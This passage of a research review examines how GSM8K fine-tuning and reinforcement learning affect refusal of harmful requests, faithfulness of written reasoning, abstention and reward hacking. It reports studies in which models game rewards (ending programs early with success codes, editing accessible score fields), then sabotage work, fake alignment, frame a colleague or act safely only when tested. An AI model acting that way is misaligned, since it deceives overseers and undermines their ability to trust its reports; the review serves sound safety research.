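They also built a control from the same stories, with questions a model can answer by copying a word from the story. For example, one GSM8K question is how many clips Natalia sold in April and May. The control question is what she sold to her friends, and the answer is "clips". The table gives the change in the harmfulness rate, in points.

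| Model | Worked solutions | Copying control | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | +8.70 | −2.18 | 10.88 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | −0.05 | −3.66 | 3.61 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | +5.75 | −0.55 | 6.30 |
| Phi-3.5-MoE | 0.00 | −5.32 | 5.32 |
| Mistral-7B | +11.28 | +7.16 | 4.12 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | +16.64 | +13.31 | 3.33 |
| OLMo2-1B | +0.29 | −4.77 | 5.06 |
| OLMoE | −0.42 | −4.39 | 3.97 |
| Average | +5.27 | −0.05 | 5.32 |

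(The main text gives the first average as 4.96, and an earlier table has slightly different figures for Mixtral and Phi-3.5-MoE.)

The control's average change of −0.05 is close to zero because six falls and two large rises roughly cancel out. The rises are in the two Mistral models, which became much more harmful even after learning to copy words, so most of the damage to them apparently has nothing to do with reasoning. These two models also account for about two thirds of the total rise after training on worked solutions.

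The last column supports Yan and colleagues better than their averages do. With only 300 requests, chance could move a single model's rate by several points. But the worked solutions did more harm than the copying control in all eight models, which would be unlikely if the two kinds of training were equally harmful. So something in the solutions adds to the harm beyond any effect of the stories. Reasoning is the obvious explanation, but the copied answers were also much shorter than the solutions, and a language model wrote them.

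Yan and colleagues also argue that harder mathematics does more damage, because training on plain calculations or on 500 problems from MATH raised the harmfulness rate by only about 1 point. But MATH problems are generally harder than GSM8K's, so they should have done more damage if only difficulty mattered. The amount of training also differed. With batches of 32, three passes over GSM8K take about 700 updates, while seven passes over 500 problems take about 110.

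The main finding holds on other tests and models. On HarmBench, the four models without a mixture-of-experts design became 5.6 points more harmful on average. One of them, OLMo2-1B, rose by 6 points, though it had hardly changed on HEx-PHI. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that LoRA fine-tuning on GSM8K substantially reduced safety in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, though less than training on harmful data did.

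How much a model's safety guardrails weaken depends on details of the training. Heimann and Jacob (2026), in *Group-Balanced Supervised Fine-Tuning for Knowledge-Intensive Domains*, fine-tuned models on material from law, medicine, code and mathematics and varied how much different kinds of token counted in the training loss. Some weightings weakened the guardrails more than others, even at the same task accuracy.

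### The style and length of the reasoning

Yan and colleagues edited the training data to test their idea about effort-saving habits. They took longer solutions to GSM8K problems, written by a language model, and had GPT-4o-mini make two versions with the right answers kept, one containing the habits and one avoiding them.

After training on the version with the habits, the harmfulness rate rose in all eight models, by about 15 points on average. It fell in five models after training on the version without them, though the average still rose by about 2 points. Nearly all of that rise came from Mixtral, whose rate rose by 29 points. The two versions were similar in length, so length can't explain the difference.

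This shows that the style of the solutions can matter a great deal. It is weaker evidence about ordinary GSM8K data, because the edits were deliberate and the habits they were based on included fabrication. Training on solutions that cut corners is close to training on mild misbehaviour, so the large effect may have more in common with emergent misalignment than with learning arithmetic. Applying the finding to reinforcement learning would require counting these habits in a model's solutions before and after GRPO on GSM8K.

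Written reasoning can also weaken refusal without further training. Qwen3 models can answer with or without a written chain of thought, and switching it on in four of them raised the harmfulness rate on HEx-PHI by 6 to 15 points. When asked for a risky trading strategy that would multiply profits tenfold, Qwen3-4B refused with reasoning switched off, but began working out what the user wanted with it on.

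GSM8K training could therefore affect refusal by changing how much a model writes before it answers. It isn't obvious whether the model would write more or less, since reinforcement learning on easy problems made solutions much longer in one of Zeng and colleagues' models and much shorter in Chen and colleagues' run. Cho and colleagues asked for step-by-step thinking on every request, so their rates may not match what users would see without that instruction.

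Yan and colleagues looked for neurons that respond more strongly when a model refuses. Switching these neurons off raised the harmfulness rate by 13 points and lowered maths accuracy by 18 points. Switching off the same number of random neurons lowered the harmfulness rate by 2 points and maths accuracy by 7. The models evidently use some of the same neurons for refusal and maths, so training on maths could weaken refusal, though not every improvement in arithmetic has to do so.

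### Training on long solutions from stronger models

Refusal weakens most after supervised fine-tuning on long chains of thought. Huang and colleagues tested s1.1-32B, one of the two supervised models in Cho and colleagues' comparison, on 1,000 BeaverTails requests. Using a different judge, they found that the rate of harmful responses rose from 16.7% to 60.4%. The two teams reported different levels, but both found a rise of at least 40 points, so the damage to this model is not an artefact of one judge.

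Two other models built on Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct also became more harmful, one reaching 50.7% and the other 29.5%. Across the three models, those that had improved more on GPQA were more harmful. Huang and colleagues infer from this that harm grows with reasoning ability. However, three models are very few, and they were trained on different data, which could explain the pattern.

Huang and colleagues then fine-tuned s1.1-32B on 1,000 harmful requests paired with refusals. Each refusal followed a short, fixed piece of reasoning in one set, DirectRefusal, and a long piece of reasoning in the other, SafeChain. The table gives the average score on AIME 2024, GPQA and MATH-500.

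| Model | Average reasoning score | Harmfulness rate |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| s1.1-32B | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| s1.1-32B after DirectRefusal | 32.5% | 0.8% |
| s1.1-32B after SafeChain | 56.3% | 30.8% |

DirectRefusal reduced the model's reasoning score to below 40.8%, its level before the model learned to reason. A simple trade-off between refusal and reasoning should only have pushed the score back towards that level. The extra loss probably occurred because the fixed text taught the model to think briefly about everything, though supervised fine-tuning itself may also have contributed. *Beyond SFT* (2025) reports that safety training by reinforcement learning gives a better balance between safety and reasoning.

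A more targeted remedy acts during the reasoning training. Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty*, first ran a model on 520 harmful requests, each followed once by a refusal and once by a harmful answer. At every layer they recorded the hidden state, the list of numbers that the layer passes on, and averaged the difference between the two cases. The result is a direction S that points from compliance towards refusal. They then added a penalty to the ordinary loss:

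L = L(supervised) + γ × average over chosen layers of [ (h − h₀) · S ]²

Here h is the model's hidden state during training, h₀ is its hidden state before training, and γ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty applies only to movement along S, so the model can change freely in other directions.

The training data were 10,000 long solutions to problems in mathematics, code and general reasoning. Without the penalty, the harmfulness rate on HEx-PHI rose from 10.0% to 20.3% in Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and from 13.3% to 25.3% in the 7B version. With the penalty, the rates ended at 10.0% and 11.3%, respectively. The penalty may also have lowered GPQA scores, which were 3 to 4 points lower with it than without it.

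In the 7B model, training had moved the hidden states away from refusal in all five layers that Zhu and colleagues first chose, and penalising those layers was enough. In the 3B model, the shifts pointed in different directions and nearly cancelled. A penalty on the seven layers they chose first failed, and it worked only when they widened the range to 14. The idea that training weakens a single refusal direction therefore fits the 7B model better than the 3B model.

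The same team also looked for the problem in other models and found it less general than expected.

| Model | Training data | Harmfulness rate before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | Long solutions | 10.0% | 20.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Long solutions | 13.3% | 25.3% |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | Long solutions, two runs | 7.0% | 6.3% and 4.7% |
| Gemma 3 4B | Long solutions | 12.7% | 5.0% |
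| Ministral 3 3B | Long solutions | 34.0% | 30.7% |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | MetaMathQA | 10.0% | 12.7% |

Ministral's result is weak evidence, because the model also lost more than half of its GPQA score and may have become less able to give harmful help. The 14B model is a better counterexample, since its GPQA score rose by 6 to 8 points while its harmfulness rate fell slightly. MetaMathQA consists of rewritten GSM8K and MATH problems, so the last row is the closest to GSM8K. The rise of 2.7 points in that row is 8 requests out of 300, which could easily be due to chance.

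### Why reinforcement learning might do less damage

Differences in data probably explain much of the contrast Cho and colleagues report between supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Their supervised models learned from long solutions by stronger models and became 15 and 34 points more harmful. In the experiments of Yan and colleagues, supervised fine-tuning on GSM8K's short solutions led to a loss of about 5 points. The two instruct models lost 2 and 4 points after reinforcement learning on mathematics. When the supervised data are also grade-school mathematics, the gap shrinks from 28 points to a few, though the models, requests and judges all differ.

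A second possible reason is that reinforcement learning trains a model on its own outputs. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared reinforcement learning with supervised training on the same prompts. They trained dozens of versions of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with different settings, separately on mathematics, science questions and tool use. Among models that had learned the new task equally well, the supervised ones had lost much more performance on older tasks, especially after training on mathematics.

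Shenfeld and colleagues found that forgetting depends on how far the model's outputs on the new task have moved from the original model's, measured by KL divergence. In their language models, KL divergence explained 71% of the variation in forgetting. They studied the link more closely in a small network that labels images of digits as even or odd. Any even digit counts as a correct label for an even image, so the network can be perfectly accurate in many ways. Reinforcement learning tended to find a solution close to the starting network, while supervised training moved the network to match whatever labels it was given.

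By the formula for P\*, the closest model to the starting model that always solves a problem is the starting model with its wrong solutions removed. Its divergence from the starting model is log(1/p), where p is the starting model's chance of solving the problem. That is 0.69 for a problem the model solves half the time and 0.05 for one it solves 95% of the time, so a model that is already good at GSM8K needs to change very little. A hired writer's solution, by contrast, may be one that the model would almost never have written.

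Two further experiments by Shenfeld and colleagues suggest that the training text matters more than the algorithm. When they gave the small network the correct labels closest to its starting behaviour, it forgot less with supervised training than with reinforcement learning. Supervised training on the outputs of a model trained by reinforcement learning did about as well as reinforcement learning itself. They also found that training a model only on its own correct answers kept reinforcement learning's advantage, although other researchers had proposed that the advantage comes from making wrong answers less likely.

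None of their tests of older abilities measured refusal, which may behave differently. Yan and colleagues fine-tuned four models on GSM8K solutions, saved eight checkpoints of each, and compared KL divergence with the change in harmfulness. The correlation was 0.89 for OLMo2-1B, 0.70 for Qwen3-4B, 0.13 for Phi-3.5-mini and −0.80 for Mistral-7B. Eight checkpoints from one run give only a rough estimate of each correlation, but KL divergence isn't a safe predictor of harmfulness when the correlation is negative in one model out of four.

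The KL penalty is the least convincing explanation for why refusal survived. Shenfeld and colleagues used no penalty, and their models still forgot little. Cho and colleagues used a β of 0.0001 for their 7B model, so the penalty for a full unit of KL divergence is one ten-thousandth of the reward for a correct answer. A KL penalty can't have protected these models, though a much stronger one might protect refusal.

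Keeping updates small also offers limited protection against weakening refusal. Morris and colleagues showed that training 13 parameters is enough to change a model's GSM8K score, and refusal may be just as easy to change if it depends largely on one direction in the hidden states. The 32-billion-parameter model became noticeably more harmful on BeaverTails even though its GSM8K score changed by only a tenth of a point.

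### An experiment that would decide

A decisive test would train copies of the same instruct model on the same 7,473 problems and change one thing at a time. The model should refuse reliably at the start but solve only about half of GSM8K, so that there is something to learn and something to lose. The useful comparisons are:

- GRPO without a KL penalty
- GRPO with a substantial penalty, such as a β of 0.04
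- supervised fine-tuning on GSM8K's own worked solutions
- supervised fine-tuning on correct solutions that the starting model wrote
- supervised fine-tuning on correct solutions from the copy trained with GRPO
- supervised fine-tuning on long solutions to the same problems from a stronger model

The copies should be compared at equal GSM8K accuracy, because a copy that learned less would probably also lose less of its tendency to refuse harmful requests. If one kind of training can't reach the accuracy of the others, the whole curves of harmfulness against accuracy should be compared instead. The explanations predict different results for these comparisons.

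| Explanation | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Training on the model's own outputs protects refusal | Supervised fine-tuning on the starting model's solutions does as little harm as GRPO |
| The KL penalty protects refusal | GRPO does clearly more harm without the penalty |
| Harm depends on how far the model moves | Copies with the same KL divergence are equally harmful, whatever the method |
| The data cause the harm | Long solutions do far more harm than GSM8K's own, which do about as much as GRPO |

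More than one of these could be true. A GRPO run with random rewards would show how much harm comes from updating the model at all, as the copying control did for supervised fine-tuning.

The expected differences are a few points, so the test needs many requests. At a harmfulness rate of 10%, comparing two models on 300 requests has a margin of error of about 5 points, which is as large as the average effect of GSM8K solutions. With 3,000 requests, the margin is about 1.5 points. Each kind of training also needs several runs, and the whole set of runs should be repeated on at least one model outside the Qwen family, because the Mistral models behaved so differently.

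The judge should separate refusals from useless answers, so that a damaged model isn't counted as safe. The test should also include harmless requests that look dangerous, to catch a model that has started refusing everything. The model should answer each request both with and without written reasoning. Some requests should be jailbreak prompts, since those were the requests where refusal rates fell in Tülu 3.

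## Effects on honesty, written reasoning and cheating

Reinforcement learning on GSM8K could also change how a model answers harmless questions. The model might write more faulty reasoning steps, guess more often instead of admitting it doesn't know, or learn to exploit weaknesses in the program that computes the reward. Researchers have measured faulty steps on GSM8K itself, but most of the evidence about guessing and cheating comes from other tasks.

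### Right answers from wrong steps

In one GSM8K problem, Tyrion goes out three times a day and changes his face mask twice each time, and the question is how many masks he uses every 2 days. A model trained only on whether its answers were right calculated 6 masks a day. It then wrote that there are "2 days in a day", multiplied 6 by 2 and gave the correct answer, 12. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) chose this example for *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* because it was especially bad.

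DeepMind researchers trained a 70-billion-parameter model on GSM8K in several ways, then had people check the steps in 200 correctly answered problems for each resulting model. Their main measure, trace error, is the share of correctly answered problems whose solution contains at least one wrong step.

The reinforcement learning was expert iteration. One version started from the base model with five solved examples in the prompt, and used no other worked solutions from GSM8K. Other versions started from a model fine-tuned on those solutions. Some runs replaced the answer check with a reward model trained either on whether final answers were correct, like OpenAI's verifier, or on people's judgments of individual steps. For each test problem, the model wrote 96 solutions, and a majority vote or a reward model selected one.

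| Training | Selection among 96 solutions | Final-answer error | Trace error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer-only RL from the base model | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Supervised, then answer-only RL | Majority vote | 20.2% | 12.1% |
| Answer-only RL from the base model | Reward model (answers) | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Reward model (answers) | 14.8% | 4.4% |
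| RL from the base model with a reward model (answers) | Reward model (answers) | 13.8% | 5.5% |
| Supervised, then RL with a reward model (answers) | Reward model (answers) | 12.7% | 3.4% |
| Supervised, then RL with a reward model (steps) | Reward model (steps) | 12.9% | 3.8% |

With majority voting, answer-only training from the base model produced about as many right answers as supervised fine-tuning, but more of those answers came from solutions with faulty steps. The difference in how often this happened was 8.4 points, slightly more than the margin of error of about 7. The two raters often disagreed. Both found an error in 7.9% of the answer-only model's solutions, and at least one did in 31.7%. The fine-tuned model did better on both measures, at 4.8% and 18.0%.

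Nobody measured the base model's trace error before training, so this doesn't show that rewarding answers made the reasoning worse. The fairest before-and-after comparison starts from the fine-tuned model. Answer-only training cut that model's wrong answers by 2 points, while its trace error moved from 11.4% to 12.1%, a change well within chance. Most likely, the model learned sound steps by imitating people's solutions, and rewarding answers afterwards didn't improve those steps or make them much worse.

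The reward model trained only on final answers also rated steps fairly well. Its ratings agreed with people's step labels 85% of the time, but with the final-answer labels only 77%. Uesato and colleagues suspect this is because a model can recognise a bad step more easily than it can work out the answer internally. When this reward model replaced the answer check during training from the base model, trace error fell from 12.4% to 5.5%. *DeepSeekMath* also used a reward model, so the later switch to exact answer checks may have lowered the quality of the steps.

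### Why answer rewards might still favour sound steps

Expert iteration only imitates successful solutions, while GRPO also makes failed ones less likely. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, prove that a simplified GRPO with large groups favours sound reasoning, provided that sound reasoning reaches the right answer more often than unsound reasoning does. The average advantages are

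sound solutions: (1 − c)(a − b) / σ

unsound solutions: −c(a − b) / σ

where c is the share of solutions with sound reasoning, a and b are the chances that a sound and an unsound solution reach the right answer, and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards.

Suppose half of a model's solutions are sound, and that 95% of the sound ones and 20% of the unsound ones end in the right number. The mean reward is 0.575 and the standard deviation is 0.494, so the average advantage is +0.76 for sound solutions and −0.76 for unsound ones. But an unsound solution that reaches the right number still gets +0.86, the same as a sound one that does, so the training discourages unsound reasoning only when it leads to a wrong number.

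Bad reasoning that usually reaches the right answer can persist, because the model learns nothing from a group of attempts at a problem when all of them succeed. Wen and colleagues saw something like this when they trained Qwen2.5-32B on competition mathematics. After 180 steps, the model answered most of the easier training problems correctly almost every time, but a substantial share of its correct solutions still had flaws. The share of sound solutions kept rising throughout the run, however. Nearly all GSM8K problems are similarly easy for a model that already does well on the dataset.

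They also repeated the pass@k comparison, counting an attempt only if its answer was correct and another language model judged its reasoning correct. Under this rule, Qwen2.5-32B trained with DAPO stayed ahead of its base model through 1,024 attempts on AIME 2024 and 2025, although the base model caught up when only answers counted. The trained model's advantage was less clear on MATH-500 and absent on Minerva. This weakens the pass@k argument for hard competition problems, but it matters less for GSM8K, where Yue and colleagues had already ruled out lucky guesses as the main explanation.

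### Steps after GRPO on GSM8K

Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues (2025), in *Local Coherence or Global Validity?*, trained Qwen2.5-0.5B with GRPO on GSM8K and used GPT-4o to label errors in its solutions. On problems that both the original and the trained model solved, the trained model's solutions were more often free of errors (up to 96%). On problems that only the trained model solved, about 85% of its solutions were free of errors. The original model's rate on those problems was 0% by definition, because the measure counts every wrong answer as a failure.

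GPT-4o was also a poor judge. It agreed with human labels on only 57.8% of a test set in which half the solutions had no error, so labelling every solution as correct would have scored 50%. A missing answer box also counted as an error, so some of the improvement may just be the model learning to use the box. Samineni and colleagues warn that steps can fit together locally without making a valid solution.

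In *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026) used the same model and dataset to compare rewards for answers with rewards for steps. A step earned credit if its result matched a calculation in GSM8K's worked solution. They measured accuracy on the whole test set and the validity of the reasoning on 45 problems.

| Reward | GSM8K accuracy | Valid solutions out of 45 |
|---|---|---|
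| No training | 33.1% | 25 |
| Final answer only | 53.8% | 18 |
| Steps only | 63.7% | 10 |
| 90% steps, 10% final answer | 61.1% | 27 |

According to the paper's abstract, step-only rewards produce more valid steps, but the paper's own results show the opposite. The number of valid solutions fell from 25 to 18 under the answer reward, which could be chance, and to 10 under the step reward, which probably isn't. The model trained with the step reward wrote long solutions that often contradicted themselves and differed in length from the worked solutions by an average of 6.5 steps. It had apparently learned to produce many of the expected numbers without connecting them properly. Rewarding steps helps only if the check can distinguish a good step from a matching number, as the human labels could in the 2022 experiments. The gain in accuracy is also uncertain, since Havrilla and colleagues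 found no benefit from a similar reward with PPO.

### Whether the reasoning explains the answer

The steps a model writes can be sound and still be a false account of how it reached its answer. For example, a model may settle on an answer immediately and then write a justification. Researchers call written reasoning faithful if it reflects what produced the answer. Faithfulness matters for safety because people hope to catch bad behaviour by reading a model's reasoning.

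*Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) gives a reason to expect that rewarding only the final answer makes written reasoning more faithful. A reward model that scores whole responses encourages reasoning that people like to read. A check on the final answer doesn't, and a model may do better if it openly weighs every clue it uses. But the check doesn't reward honesty either, so the effect has to be measured.

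One test is to cut the reasoning short and see whether the answer changes. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, define the causal importance of reasoning as

CIR = (1/T) Σₖ JS(pₖ, p_T)

Here T is the number of tokens in the reasoning, pₖ is the probability the model gives its final answer after only the first k tokens, and JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two probabilities are equal. A score near zero means the model's answer was already settled before it wrote the reasoning.

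One study applied reinforcement learning to Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on 40 Reasoning Gym tasks. The score fell on 19 tasks and ended below 0.1 on 18. On 17 tasks it also became harder for another model to recover the answer from the reasoning alone. Both measures rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 points.

This is probably because many of these tasks don't require written reasoning. When Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues trained copies of the model to answer immediately, the copies scored about 5 points higher on the tasks where both measures had ended low. On the other tasks, writing out the reasoning raised scores by 18 points. GSM8K probably does require written reasoning, at least for weak models, since GPT-3 did far worse when Cobbe and colleagues trained it to skip the steps. A strong model that can do the arithmetic without writing it out might depend much less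 on its written steps.

Another test adds a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours a certain answer. If the hint changes the model's answer, faithful reasoning should mention it. Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *CRoS*, trained Gemma-3-4B on a logic task and a number game. When a hint changed the answer, the reasoning acknowledged it 20.2% of the time before answer-only training and 18.8% after. The rate fell for three kinds of hint and rose for the fourth, so there is little sign of a general change, and the low starting rate is a bigger problem than the drop.

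Attempts to reward faithfulness directly have had mixed results. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues added CIR to the reward and found that the answer depended more on the reasoning, with no loss of accuracy. But when Yu, Chen and colleagues did the same, acknowledgement of hints fell to 10.7% and the average reasoning shrank to 316 tokens, compared with 1,890 under the answer reward. A model can raise its CIR by leaving useful information until the end. The reward designed by Yu, Chen and colleagues instead compares the probability of the answer under the original reasoning and under the same steps in scrambled order. It raised acknowledgement to 34.0%, but the model also followed hints more often and declined fewer unanswerable questions.

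Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026), in *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, tracked two models over 800 steps of GRPO. A monitor read each model's reasoning, and the score was the monitor's sensitivity multiplied by its specificity, so 1 is perfect. When the models trained only on mathematics, the score rose by 0.11 at its best point in the first 300 steps, then fell by 0.04. When they trained on instructions with checkable constraints, it rose by 0.17 early and another 0.03 later. Picking the best early point somewhat exaggerates the early gains. Xiong and colleagues link the gains mainly to less varied responses and more attention to the prompt, and found no sign that the models had come to rely more on their reasoning.

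Comparisons between released models appear to show much larger effects. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) reports that written steps were necessary to the answer on 4% of maths problems for DeepSeek-V3.2 and on 91% for R1-32B, and attributes the difference to reinforcement learning. But these models differ in many other ways, and DeepSeek made R1-32B by supervised fine-tuning on the larger R1's outputs. The paper's Grok and Gemini models don't fit the pattern, and *RFEval* (2026) concludes that reinforcement learning can reduce faithfulness. The studies that followed one model through training are better evidence. They found modest changes that depended on the task, but none of them trained a model on GSM8K.

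### Problems that have no answer

Every GSM8K problem is meant to have an answer, so a model that trains on it gets no reward for saying that it doesn't know. Song, Shi and Zhao (2025) studied the effect of this incentive in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*. They trained four models with PPO on about 40,000 harder competition problems from DeepScaleR, and used GSM8K only as a test. In every prompt, they told the model to answer "I don't know" if it didn't know.

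After training, the models almost never declined unanswerable problems. On 600 unanswerable word problems, the share that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct declined fell from 30% to 8%. The paper's headline figure, a reduction of more than 80%, is relative to starting rates that were low, since the models answered most unanswerable problems before training.

As a remedy, Song and colleagues replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable ones, for which only "I don't know" earned the reward. They used OpenAI's o3-mini to create these by altering ordinary problems, for instance by deleting a necessary fact. The table shows results after training with and without the replacements.

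| Model | Declined, unanswerable word problems | Declined, unanswerable factual questions | GSM8K accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% → 81% | 1% → 94% | 90% → 88% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8% → 85% | 9% → 99% | 90% → 85% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% → 4% | 16% → 35% | 80% → 80% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% → 79% | 1% → 70% | 83% → 79% |

The smallest model began to decline most unanswerable problems only when they made up 30% of the training data, a higher share than for the larger models. When they made up 50%, Qwen2.5-7B's average accuracy on answerable problems fell from about 55% to 45%.

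The reward explains both the benefit and the drawback. Let u be the chance that a problem is unanswerable, as far as the model can tell, and q its chance of solving the problem if there is an answer. Saying "I don't know" earns u on average, and attempting an answer earns (1 − u)q. If every training problem has an answer, u is zero and guessing is never worse than declining. If some don't, declining earns more once u exceeds q/(1 + q), which is 47% for a problem the model would solve 90% of the time and 9% for one it would solve 10% of the time. The reward therefore also encourages the model to give up on hard problems that do have answers, which may be why every model lost 3 to 10 points on the AMC 2023 competition.

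All 1,032 questions in the factual test are unanswerable, such as where all aliens are located, and a model that declined every one would score 100%. The tests with answerable questions covered only mathematics, so the paper can't show whether the trained models would still answer ordinary factual questions. In a sample checked by hand, about 13% of the altered problems were still answerable or otherwise faulty, which means the training sometimes rewarded the wrong response.

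The same incentive exists in ordinary GSM8K training, but its effect there may be smaller. Yu, Chen and colleagues found that answer-only training on their logic task and number game reduced how often the model declined to answer one set of unanswerable questions only slightly, from 70.2% to 68.7%. However, the reasoning model that Tu and colleagues tested on factual questions had almost stopped declining to answer. Penalizing wrong answers would be another remedy. If a right answer scored 1, a wrong one −1 and "I don't know" 0, guessing would raise the expected score only when the model was more likely to be right than wrong.

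### What a GSM8K answer check leaves open

In the usual set-up, a model training on GSM8K can only write text. It can't change the stored answer or the program that compares the numbers. Blind guessing hardly ever works either, because the answer can be almost any whole number. Apart from any bonus for format, that leaves a few weaknesses:

- A lenient extractor may let a model earn the reward by listing several candidates.
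- After many passes over the same 7,473 problems, a model may remember some of the answers.
- If a language model does the grading, persuasive text may influence it.

These mostly inflate the reward without teaching the model anything resembling sabotage. Comparing the training reward with accuracy on new problems, scored by a different extractor, would expose most of them.

Coding tasks are much easier to cheat on, because the model's program may run in the same place as the tests that grade it. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic first told a model about several cheats, such as ending the program early with a code that signals success. They did this either in the prompt or through further training on synthetic documents about the cheats. They then trained the model with reinforcement learning on coding tasks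 where the cheats worked.

Once the model had learned to cheat, it also cooperated with malicious users, sabotaged work and pretended to share its developers' aims in unrelated tests. Three measures reduced this behavior: preventing the cheating, adding varied safety training, and telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable. The success of the last measure suggests that the harm comes less from the cheating itself than from learning to do something the model treats as forbidden. A model that reaches the right answer on GSM8K through a lucky arithmetic mistake is not doing something it treats as forbidden.

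### A mixed replication

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, repeated the experiment with open models in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026). It trained two Olmo 3 models and two of OpenAI's GPT-OSS models on programming problems with built-in weaknesses. When the prompt included descriptions of the cheats and an instruction not to use them, all four models learned to cheat in most runs. When the cheats were described only in about 70,000 synthetic documents that the models had been trained on, only the Olmo models learned to cheat.

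The table shows how often the Olmo models in the document version misbehaved in six misalignment tests. One test, Frame Colleague, gives the model a chance to frame a colleague. The last column is calculated from the published rates.

| Model | Average of six tests | Frame Colleague | Average of the other five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B, first run | 12.8% | 65% | 2.4% |
| Olmo 3 7B, second run | 10.0% | 39% | 4.2% |
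| Olmo 3 32B, first run | 6.3% | 25% | 2.5% |
| Olmo 3 32B, second run | 5.7% | 15% | 3.8% |

Most of the misalignment in three of the four runs comes from a single test. The 32B model was clearly more misaligned than a copy trained on the same tasks with the cheats disabled. The difference was less certain for the 7B model, because its copy had also become slightly more misaligned. The synthetic documents alone had made two of the four models more misaligned before any reinforcement learning. In another version that combined documents and prompts, GPT-OSS-120B became less misaligned. Cheating can evidently lead to other bad behaviour, but the extent depends heavily on the model and the set-up.

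Golechha and colleagues also found that with a stronger KL penalty, Olmo 3 32B more often worked towards an honest solution in its reasoning and then cheated. The penalty may have kept the reasoning close to the original model's while the reward changed what the model finally submitted. If so, the penalty, which is meant to limit side effects, could make them harder to notice.

*Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* (2026) tested reinforcement learning in four other flawed environments. Models learned to act safely only when a situation looked like a test, to claim too often that their answers were correct, to copy text that raised an automatic score, and to change a score field they could access. These habits carried over to other tasks in limited ways, and passed to other models trained on the first models' outputs. Ordinary performance often stayed level or improved, so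 a good GSM8K score would not rule out such a habit. But an exact answer check can't be exploited in any of these four ways, though some would become possible if a developer also let the model grade itself or gave it access to its score.

### Bad solutions to GSM8K questions

Two studies of supervised training show that GSM8K questions can be used for harmful training. Neither used reinforcement learning, so they do not test what ordinary RLVR on GSM8K does.

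In *Persona Vectors*, Chen, Arditi and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on answers that contained deliberate mistakes. One of their datasets paired GSM8K questions with wrong solutions. Training on flawed mathematics made the models more likely to give malicious answers to unrelated questions, and the datasets with mistakes also tended to increase flattery and invented facts. A plausible explanation is that repeatedly giving wrong answers fits a careless or hostile character better than a helpful one.

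*Persona Vectors* trained models on wrong solutions, whereas RLVR makes wrong solutions less likely, except on the few problems whose stored answer is wrong.

In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) made a GPT-4.1 model misaligned by training it on insecure code, then had it write out its reasoning on GSM8K questions. They removed every solution that had a wrong answer or that a judge model flagged as suspicious. A fresh copy of GPT-4.1 trained on the remaining correct solutions gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions nearly 10% of the time, compared with under 1% for copies trained on solutions from normal models.

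A correct final answer therefore doesn't make a solution safe to imitate. The effect depended on both models starting from the same or nearly the same parameters, and mostly disappeared between different models. In RLVR the model learns from its own solutions, so there is no separate teacher to pass on a bad trait. The risk applies more to developers who fine-tune one version of a model on correct GSM8K solutions from another, since the usual filter for right answers would not remove such a trait.
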